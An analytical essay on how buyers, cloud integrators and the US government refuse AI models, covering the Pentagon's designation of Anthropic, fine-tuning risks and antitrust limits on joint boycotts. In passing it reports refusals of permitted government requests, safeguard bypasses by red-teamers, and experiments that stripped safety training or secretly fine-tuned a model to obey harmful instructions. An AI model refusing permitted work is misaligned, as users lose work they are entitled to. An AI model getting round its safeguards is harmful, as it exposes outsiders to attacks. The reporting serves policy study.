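The opt-in and the encryption protected everyone who used Recall, while the November default protected only organisations and their staff. These changes did not end the objections. In September 2026 The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* reported that a researcher who had broken into the original version had got into the new one with an ordinary Windows login. Microsoft replied that the feature was working as designed. A worried organisation could leave Recall off and keep the rest of Windows, so the feature was easy to refuse, but Microsoft lost little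 money when organisations did so.

### Harm to buyers and harm to outsiders

In these three cases, the buyers' stated reasons were almost all about harm to themselves. They worried about their source code, their records and their clients' data. Grad's policy at Massive also mentions harm to users and clients, but a company has a financial reason to protect people who can sue it or take their business elsewhere. None of the buyers mentioned people they had no dealings with, such as the victims of a hacker who uses the same software.

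This evidence supports the hypothesis that buyers refuse mainly over harms they would bear themselves, but the cases are not a representative sample. The main danger of all three products was leaks, so buyers had little reason to refuse them to protect other people. A company that rejects a model for ethical reasons may also never say so publicly.

Surveys of buyers do not show whether businesses refuse unsafe models. In November 2024 the investment firm Menlo Ventures published a survey of 600 IT decision-makers at US companies. Among companies that had switched models, 46% gave security and safety as a reason, compared with 44% for price and 42% for performance. But a company worried about leaks and one worried about biological weapons would have chosen the same answer. Menlo has also invested in Anthropic, which markets itself partly on safety. A more useful survey would ask whether buyers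 had ever rejected a model that was safe for them but dangerous to other people.

Buyers have little financial reason to refuse an unsafe model, since hackers could still use a model that a bank had refused. Liability can change this, so a company may take an injury to a stranger more seriously than it would under its ethics policy alone.

Amazon provides the best counterexample. In June 2026 its cybersecurity researchers reported that they had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and could use the model to find software flaws and potentially exploit them. Anthropic said this report prompted the government's concerns, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, which Anthropic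 said forced it to withdraw both models for everyone. On 30 June Anthropic made Fable 5 widely available again, but restored Mythos 5 only to government-approved US organisations.

The danger was largely to outsiders, and Amazon had a lot to lose because it sells Claude and owns part of Anthropic. It also had its own reasons to worry, since hackers could use Fable 5 to attack its cloud and its customers. Amazon's researchers supplied information, and the government refused the models. That had a far more drastic effect than Amazon could have had by dropping the model from its catalogue. But AP's account does not show that Amazon wanted the models withdrawn.

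### Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board

An integrator would have more influence if it could examine a model before the developer released it. Microsoft had the strongest known arrangement of this kind. In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the review process for a joint Deployment Safety Board. In a document for the UK's AI safety summit, Microsoft (2023) said the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached one needed a review before its first release or before "downstream deployment", which would include building it into a Microsoft product. The review examined the model's capabilities, and the companies had used it on models including GPT-4.

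On paper, this gave Microsoft a say before customers had the model. But Microsoft describes a duty to review and doesn't explain which company would decide if they disagreed, so its account doesn't establish that it could veto an OpenAI release. The board is not publicly known to have stopped one.

The board's best-known failure came in 2022, when Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Microsoft first denied, then confirmed, that the test had used GPT-4. Part of the confusion may have come from older experiments. Microsoft told Semafor in 2023 that it had been testing chat features in India with earlier models since late 2020.

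Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the episode in 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said that the model did not pose a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents as the technology became more powerful, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, testified that she thought the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

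Intermediaries can only act as a check by refusing models if they are more cautious than the developer, or cautious about different things. Microsoft, which was in a hurry to compete with Google in search, was reportedly less cautious than OpenAI about putting GPT-4 into Bing. Warren, in *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to take its time. Microsoft launched the new Bing anyway, and its chatbot became notorious for disturbing conversations.

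It is unclear whether the board still exists after the companies' later agreements, including the restructuring of OpenAI in October 2025. If it does, an objection from Microsoft would now matter less, because OpenAI also sells its models through Amazon's and Google's clouds. OpenAI's leaders based their decision to release GPT-6 Astra on an internal report, and nothing suggests they needed Microsoft's consent.

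### How an integrator becomes dependent

Most companies that build models into their products have far less influence than Microsoft. They build their software around one model's quirks and promise their own customers features that rely on it. When the developer replaces that model, taking the new version is usually the easiest choice. In a mid-2025 Menlo survey, 66% of respondents had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier within the past year, and only 11% had changed supplier.

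Fine-tuning makes a business customer more dependent on the developer. A law firm, for example, might use the developer's API to train a hosted model on thousands of its own contracts. The trained model runs only on the developer's servers, and if the developer retires the underlying model, the firm has to fine-tune and test a replacement. A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model avoids this problem because it can keep its own copy, but it has to run and secure that copy itself.

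### When the integrator changes the model

An integrator can also create dangers that the developer's tests never covered. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines companies and individuals that modify someone else's model, including by fine-tuning it or adding scaffolding, which is software that organises a model's work or turns it into an agent. OpenClaw is scaffolding, and the companies that banned it objected to what a model could do inside it rather than to one particular model.

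Modifications can increase risk by weakening a model's safeguards. Williams and colleagues cite research in which people cheaply removed a model's safety training while keeping most of its abilities. In another experiment, researchers secretly trained GPT-4 through OpenAI's API to act on harmful instructions, and OpenAI's defences did not detect it. Integrators can also weaken safeguards by accident, because fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes has that effect. The law firm, for example, could make its model easier to jailbreak while training it to handle contracts better.

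Modifications can also make a model more capable. The paper draws on work by Davidson and colleagues, who estimated how much extra training computation a developer would need to match the improvement from various techniques. Most of the techniques, such as teaching a model to use tools or having it choose between several answers, improved the model as much as increasing training computation more than fivefold, and many matched a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A model that fell just short of a danger threshold at release could therefore cross it after an integrator modifies it.

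The integrator may have changed the model since the tests described in the developer's system card. A buyer should therefore ask the integrator what it changed and whether it repeated the safety tests afterwards. The integrator may not be able to answer fully, because it often knows little about how the developer built the model. The developer can't predict every modification. If something goes wrong, the developer and the integrator can blame each other, which also weakens an integrator's complaint to a regulator.

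Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases in which a modification had caused harm, perhaps because it is difficult to trace harm back to a modification. They recommend voluntary guidance, along with rules requiring developers to reduce the risks from modification, for example by limiting what customers can change. They would add duties for integrators only where these companies could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level, since there are thousands of integrators and many are small.

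Such limits would prevent some dangerous changes, but they would also give developers more control over integrators. A software firm that could not adjust a model would have to either refuse it or wait for the developer to fix any fault. The EU has so far left integrators considerable freedom. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the modified model's legal provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning costs less than 1% as much as the original training, so it falls far below that threshold, even when it removes the model's safeguards.

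## The Pentagon's refusal of Claude over its usage restrictions

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense stopped buying Claude because Anthropic would not let the department use it for everything the law allows. The companies that banned OpenClaw wanted a safer product, while the Pentagon wanted looser terms. It also went further than an ordinary customer could, by restricting what its suppliers did with Claude. (The administration calls the department the Department of War, a name that also appears in the court papers.)

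### From the contract to the deadline

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200m.

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were already looser than its commercial ones. For example, they allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and attacks it without a person making the decision.

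In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put a similar clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so the demand also applied to Anthropic's rivals.

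Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised the same concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5pm on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February.

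At 3:47pm on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic.

The formal designation, dated 3 March, reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that they were "very close" to an agreement, but they did not reach one.

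### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon mainly argued that Congress and the president set the limits on what the military may do, and that a company that adds its own limits gains some control over operations without answering to voters. The Pentagon also said that it did not intend to use Claude for either of the prohibited purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

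Someone still has to decide the borderline cases. A commander might need to know within minutes whether a system that shoots down aircraft counts as lethal autonomous warfare. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but the Pentagon saw it as a demand for a role in military decisions.

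The Pentagon also doubted that Claude would follow its instructions. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and in 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. An Anthropic executive had also questioned another contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Michael feared that the company might disable the model or alter its behaviour during the fighting.

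### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and that a mistake could be catastrophic. It also argued that "lawful" was too weak a standard for surveillance, because lawmakers wrote the existing rules before AI made much more extensive monitoring possible.

Anthropic also denied that it could interfere with an operation. The two restrictions were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested each new model before anyone used it. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the military operation its executive had asked about. He offered to help the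 Pentagon switch if it preferred another supplier.

The Pentagon had good reason not to buy Claude on these terms, since any army would want to settle borderline cases itself. Its claim that Anthropic was a security threat was much weaker. By the summer, its lawyers had stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use. They argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. A risk shared by all such models is hardly a reason to single out Anthropic, though it is a reason to test every supplier's models.

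### Declining to buy and designating a supplier

A customer that declines to buy a product decides only for itself, but a supply-chain designation also binds other companies. A defence contractor, for example, might build Claude into a targeting system for the Pentagon and also use it to run its payroll.

- If the Pentagon just stops buying Claude for its own staff, the contractor can keep using it for both.
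- If the Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the contractor has to remove Claude from the targeting system but can keep it for payroll.
- Under Hegseth's announcement, the contractor would have had to give up Claude completely or lose its military business.

The government soon retreated from the last of these. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that the Justice Department told the California court that the formal designation at issue there did not stop contractors from using Claude on work for other customers. Contractors could even use Claude as a general tool to write software for a military system, the department said, though the Pentagon could forbid that separately. Kilpatrick Townsend, another law firm, concluded that Hegseth's broader ban had no legal effect.

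### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. The law firm Jones Walker explains that one covers the Pentagon's most sensitive systems and the other applies across federal purchasing. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can use it | The defence secretary | The head of a federal agency |
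| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct it covers | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other manipulation |
| What the government can do | Exclude a supplier from work on national security systems | Bar the supplier from an agency's contracts and subcontracts |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
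| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August 2026 | The Pentagon won on 25 September 2026 |

Both laws require the official to find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

### The California ruling

Judge Lin had temporarily blocked the California measures on 26 March, and in August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic also did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk under § 3252, and that law did not allow Hegseth to forbid contractors to do unrelated business with the company.

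She relied heavily on the government's own words in finding retaliation. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In his memo, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael said the risk had grown partly because the company had become hostile in the press. The California court found that the records did not mention a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public, although Anthropic had kept its two restrictions throughout its work for the Pentagon.

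The government's other actions also made the threat hard to believe. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, which makes little sense if Claude is dangerous. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, by April.

Lin's March order expressly left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers, and she repeated in August that it could choose any supplier it liked.

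### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and dissent

The appeals court in Washington took a different view, and in April it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case continued. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the Pentagon's lack of trust in Anthropic could justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

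The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for its decision. Anthropic admitted that it trained restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had already stopped government users from completing tasks. The question about the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

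The judges rejected the claim of retaliation. In their view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. They also found that the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and given it a fair chance to object.

Most of the disagreement concerned the word "manipulate". *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains the two readings. The majority took the word to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive. What mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". By that standard, a supplier that openly limits how its product works can be a supply-chain risk.

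Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at hostile actors who use deception. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Courthouse News). She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon found unreasonable would count as a risk. Frazier (2026) also criticises the majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to different threats.

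Henderson's reading fits the statute better. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, so it probably means something similarly hostile. But the wording gives the majority some support, because § 4713 refers to "any person", whereas § 3252 requires "an adversary".

Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes, but the courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Lin also reviewed Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's announcement, which contained the most openly hostile language. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion and gave the Pentagon more deference on national security.

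On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it.

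### How the clouds read the order

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the US military. If they had taken Hegseth's announcement literally, they would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic depends on them for sales and computing power, so it could have lost far more than a government contract.

Within days of the formal designation, all three said they would keep selling Claude to customers for work unrelated to the Pentagon, The Decoder reported. Microsoft said its lawyers had studied the designation and concluded that it could do so. Amazon said it would help customers move their Pentagon work to other models.

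The three cloud providers therefore acted as a buffer between the government and Anthropic. They kept a social media post from becoming a near-total ban almost three weeks before Judge Lin blocked it. They could do this because their lawyers could compare the post with the statute, and because the Pentagon would have struggled to replace all three providers. Their financial ties to Anthropic also gave them a reason to protect it.

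Smaller companies were more easily frightened, and they extended the ban beyond what the law required. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner replaced Claude with a rival's model to serve a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. For a small contractor, switching models may be cheaper than paying a lawyer to find out whether it has to.

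Even the largest clouds obeyed the part of the order that had a legal basis and dropped Claude from Pentagon work. They offer even less protection when the government deals with the developer directly. When the Commerce Department's order in June led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the clouds could no longer sell either model.

This kind of buffer works whether or not the government is right. If Hegseth had announced a sweeping ban on a model that really was sabotaging its users, the cloud providers' lawyers could have read the ban just as narrowly, and the model would have stayed on sale.

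### What Anthropic gave up and what it lost

The Pentagon got its largest concession through ordinary negotiations, before it designated anyone. When it asked for "all lawful uses" in autumn 2025, Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions. The threats and designations that followed are not publicly known to have won anything more. By early December 2026, Anthropic had not announced that it would give up either of its two remaining restrictions.

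The contract itself gave the Pentagon little financial leverage. It was worth at most about $100m a year, or 2% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, the same amount was about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualized revenue. The designation was a way to add the shares of the Pentagon's contractors to its own in the formula for a developer's loss.

Anthropic told the California court that the measures, if all took effect, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars and its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50% to 100%. Lin blocked most of the measures after a month. In September, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic said the designation had already cost it billions and damaged its reputation before its share sale.

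Both claims are hard to check. Anthropic's revenue grew very quickly in 2026, but it might have grown faster without the dispute. The dispute also brought the company some customers. Many people switched to Claude in support, and it became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store just after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic.

A developer that cared only about money might still have accepted the Pentagon's terms in February, when it could not know whether a court would step in. Anthropic told the court that removing the last two restrictions would erode its founding purpose. A buyer has less influence over a developer that values something more than the sale. A buyer that wants more caution would likewise have less influence over a developer as committed to releasing its models quickly as Anthropic was to its restrictions.

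### The terms that rivals accepted

The Pentagon could buy from other AI companies, so it didn't need Anthropic to give in. In 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200m each with OpenAI, Google and xAI. In February 2026, before Anthropic's deadline, xAI reportedly accepted "all lawful use" for work on classified systems.

Hours after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon for classified work. The agreement let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but referred to existing laws and policies on surveillance and on human control over the use of force. OpenAI also kept control of its safety filters and arranged for its engineers to stay involved. Within days, after heavy criticism, it added a clause against intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

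OpenAI argued that its agreement contained more safeguards than Anthropic's had. Amodei disagreed, calling the technical safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to staff that later leaked.

The companies' approaches differ most when the law allows something the developer considers dangerous. Anthropic's contract would have prohibited the two uses whether or not they were legal. OpenAI's depends more on the law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI said the agreement fixed those rules as they stood when it signed, so a later change could not loosen them. But Pentagon policy in 2026 did not ban autonomous weapons. It required "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Pentagon has wide latitude to interpret.

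In April, The Information reported that Google had also agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful government purpose in classified work.

The refusal therefore probably had more effect on the market than on Anthropic. Rivals could see what had happened to a company that refused to lift its restrictions, and could win its Pentagon business by accepting the terms it had rejected. How many restrictions they gave up is less clear. Hegseth said that the other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, so some may never have had comparable restrictions.

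A large customer that wants safer models could put a safety requirement in every AI contract, as Hegseth did with his clause, and developers would then have to compete to meet it. Few private companies spend enough for this to work, and none can designate a developer a supply-chain risk.

### Grok and the federal agencies

The US government also turned away a model for apparent safety reasons, but the refusal did not last. The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges purchases for other federal agencies. According to Wired, the GSA was preparing to offer them Grok in the summer of 2025, but dropped its developer, xAI, from the plan after Grok praised Hitler in July. In August the GSA announced cheap deals for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not xAI.

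At the end of August, Wired reported that a GSA official had told staff to put Grok back on the list as soon as possible, on instructions from the White House. On 25 September the GSA announced that each agency could pay 42 cents to use Grok for 18 months.

xAI's fixes and its belated safety report had given the GSA some grounds to reconsider. But Wired's account attributes the reversal to the White House, not to a new test. Microsoft put Grok 4 on general sale four days after the GSA's announcement, though with a filter and a warning to customers.

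The Pentagon had never stopped dealing with xAI. It announced its agreement with the company on 14 July 2025, a week after the posts about Hitler began. Seven months later it broke with Anthropic, whose models it had consistently praised, over two restrictions on their use. Officials who test a model for the government can recommend refusing it, but their political superiors can overrule them, or refuse a different model for reasons unrelated to its safety.

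## Joint refusal and competition law

Hegseth could order the Pentagon's contractors to join its refusal of Claude. Private companies can refuse a model together only if they agree to or each happen to make the same decision. An agreement gives a company much more reason to refuse, but competition law limits what companies can agree on. A company can usually turn a developer away on its own, but a group boycott, an agreement among several firms not to deal with another firm, can be illegal even if its members only want a safer product.

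### Why each company waits for the others

Suppose *n* companies use a model with a fault. A company that refuses the model suffers a loss *c*, such as lost fees or disruption. The developer repairs the model only if at least *k* companies refuse, and every company then gains *b*, including those that never refused.

A company's refusal changes the outcome only if exactly *k* − 1 of the others refuse. If fewer do, the developer ignores them all, and if more do, it makes the repair anyway. So refusing is worthwhile only if the chance of being decisive is greater than *c*/*b*.

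With ten companies and a threshold of six, a company is decisive if exactly five of the other nine refuse, which can happen in 126 ways. If each refuses independently with probability 0.5, the chance is 126 × 0.5⁹, or about 25%, so *b* must be more than about 4*c*. If each refuses with probability 0.2, the chance is 126 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8⁴, or about 1.7%, and *b* must be more than about 60*c*. A company that would lose $50m by refusing would need to gain about $200m from the repair in the first case and $3bn in the second.

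Companies that expect little support therefore have little reason to refuse, even if all ten would be better off with the repair. Very strong support also weakens the incentive, because the developer will probably make the repair anyway. If each of the others refuses with probability 0.8, a company's own refusal has only a 6.6% chance of being decisive. That chance never exceeds about 26%, so a company deciding independently has reason to refuse only if it would gain nearly four times as much from the repair as refusing costs it.

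Public commitments can help. If three companies announce an irrevocable refusal, only three of the other seven need to join them. When each of those seven is unlikely to refuse, their announcement greatly raises the chance that one more refusal will be decisive. But the first three companies pay *c* with no assurance that anyone will follow.

A conditional promise removes most of that risk. Each company promises to refuse if at least five others make the same promise. If too few sign, nobody refuses. The table shows how large *b* must be for a company to refuse or, in the last row, to sign.

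| What the companies do | Others join with probability 0.2 | Others join with probability 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide independently | 60*c* | 4*c* |
| Decide after three have committed publicly | 4*c* | 4*c* |
| Make conditional promises | 1.2*c* | 2*c* |

The last row is still above *c* because more than six companies may sign, in which case some of them pay for a repair that would have happened without them.

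Real cloud providers face a harder problem than this, because one that keeps selling the model can also win customers from those that stopped. But a company can sometimes protect itself by refusing alone, as when a bank refuses a model that leaks data. Companies are most tempted to wait for others to act when the model mainly harms outsiders, such as the victims of hackers, because each company gains little if the model is fixed.

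Conditional promises are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that Toys "R" Us had organised toy makers to boycott discount warehouse clubs. Part of the evidence was that the toy makers were willing to limit what they sold to the clubs only if their competitors did the same.

### When a joint refusal is illegal in the United States

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts apply it in two main ways (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). They usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, a test called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, so companies cannot defend them by showing good effects. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

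The Supreme Court used to be very strict about boycotts. In *Fashion Originators' Guild* (1941), dressmakers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked cheap copies of their designs. Their guild sent inspectors into shops and held its own hearings. The Court ruled against the guild and said the boycott would have been illegal even if copying the designs was also illegal. Cloud providers would be taking a similar risk if they agreed to cut off every software firm that used a model they considered unsafe.

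*Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) narrowed the rule. A buying cooperative of office-supply shops expelled a member without explanation. The Court held that the expulsion was not illegal per se unless the cooperative had market power or control over something its competitors needed. A few hospitals that jointly turned down a chatbot would have neither. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together might have one or both, since they accounted for more than 60% of world spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, although a developer can still sell through its own website.

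A year later, in *Indiana Federation of Dentists*, the Court said that it had generally limited the strict rule to cases where firms with market power boycott suppliers or customers to discourage them from dealing with a competitor. The dentists had agreed to withhold X-rays that insurers wanted for checking whether treatments were necessary. The Court applied the rule of reason but still ruled against the dentists, because their agreement had deprived insurers of something they wanted. It did not need a detailed study of the market to find harm.

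Hospitals that refuse a model until its developer fixes it are not trying to shut out a competing hospital, so a court would probably judge their agreement by its effects. The large cloud providers are in a weaker position because they make their own models. If Google and Amazon jointly refused GPT-6 Astra, they would be shutting out a competitor of Gemini and Nova.

### Safety and ethics as a defence

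Good intentions give companies limited protection under competition law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (O'Keefe 2021, *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*). Companies may argue that a rule makes competition work better, for example by giving customers accurate information, but not that competition itself is too dangerous.

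The best reason for clouds to refuse a model jointly is that competition pushes each of them to list a model the others have refused. A court would be less receptive to this reason than to the argument that business customers can't test models themselves and need a reliable standard to compare them. According to O’Keefe, only benefits to consumers in the market count, not benefits to the general public. A standard against models that deceive their users would therefore be easier to defend than one against models that help hackers attack strangers.

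Courts sometimes consider the reasons for an ethical rule before deciding whether it is illegal. The American Medical Association once barred doctors from working with chiropractors, on the grounds that chiropractic was unscientific. In *Wilk* (1983), an appeals court held that the association's concern for patients was enough reason not to condemn the ban automatically. The association eventually lost, partly because it had not shown that a less restrictive measure would have failed. If cloud providers boycotted a model, its developer could likewise argue that they had not shown that publishing their test results would have been inadequate.

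The First Amendment protects some boycotts completely. In *Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that Black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi, had a right to boycott white merchants peacefully to demand equal treatment. But in 1990 the Court refused to extend this protection to lawyers who stopped taking poor defendants' cases until the city of Washington raised their fees, because the lawyers stood to gain financially. A campaign group that urged the public to stop using an unsafe chatbot would probably be protected. Competing cloud providers that jointly refused to sell it probably would not be, because each has a financial interest in which models the others sell.

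### The position in the EU

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition. The European Commission usually treats collective boycotts as restrictions by object, so it doesn't need to prove that they did any harm. It can fine each company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The companies can still defend an agreement that brings real benefits if it gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Shared standards are easier to defend. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard is normally lawful if anyone affected can take part in writing it, the process is transparent, companies are free to ignore it and everyone has fair access to it. A common safety test that cloud providers may use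 as they wish could meet those conditions, but a pact to drop every model that fails the test would not, because providers would not be free to ignore the result.

### X's lawsuit and the FTC's orders

Two American disputes about advertising show how the law might apply to shared safety standards. Both involved the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), a group that the World Federation of Advertisers set up in 2019 to help companies keep their advertisements away from harmful content.

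X sued the federation and several large advertisers in 2024. MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit* reports X's claims that at least 18 GARM members stopped advertising on the site in the weeks after Musk bought it, and that the boycott cost it billions of dollars. On 26 March 2026 a federal judge in Texas, Jane Boyle, dismissed the case for lack of antitrust injury. A private company can win damages only for a loss that comes from reduced competition. Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm for one of the advertisers, quotes Boyle as writing that X's only complaint was that "its customers collectively chose X's competitors over X".

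On 15 April 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and eight states sued Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, three of the largest agencies that buy advertising space for clients. The FTC's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the six biggest agency groups had agreed on a common "Brand Safety Floor", a list of content unfit for any advertising. The six groups handled 52% of US media spending in 2023. The list began with uncontroversial categories such as online piracy, but the agencies added "misinformation" in June 2022, according to Law360's *FTC Focus* (2026). The FTC alleged that this had cut the income of conservative news sites, and that advertisers had lost the better and cheaper tools the agencies would have developed had they competed on brand safety.

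The three agencies settled the same day. Havas settled later, and an FTC merger settlement from September 2025 already covered the other two groups.

| | X's lawsuit | The FTC's cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who brought it | The company that lost business | A regulator and eight states |
| Who allegedly agreed | Mostly advertisers, which buy space for themselves | Agencies, which compete to buy it for others |
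| Alleged harm | X lost revenue | Advertisers lost the benefits of competition between agencies |
| Result | The judge dismissed it, and X appealed | The agencies accepted court orders |

The two results are compatible because the FTC, unlike private plaintiffs, does not have to show antitrust injury. The FTC also described a different harm, to the agencies' clients rather than to the websites. No judge decided whether the FTC was right about the law, because the agencies settled without admitting anything.

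The orders are also narrower than news reports might suggest. The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to Dentsu US, Inc* (2026) mainly forbids Dentsu to agree with other agencies to avoid publishers because of their news or political commentary, or to choose publishers by their political views. Dentsu can still make ordinary business decisions by itself and follow a client's own list of sites to avoid, but it may not offer that list to another client. The order lasts ten years.

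X's case may not be over. X settled with the federation in July (Holt, 2026, *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute*), but it asked the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, to revive its claims against ten advertisers. The Justice Department sided with X (MediaPost, 2026, *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers*). The advertisers replied that X sued only because it had lost customers to competitors (Law360, *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*).

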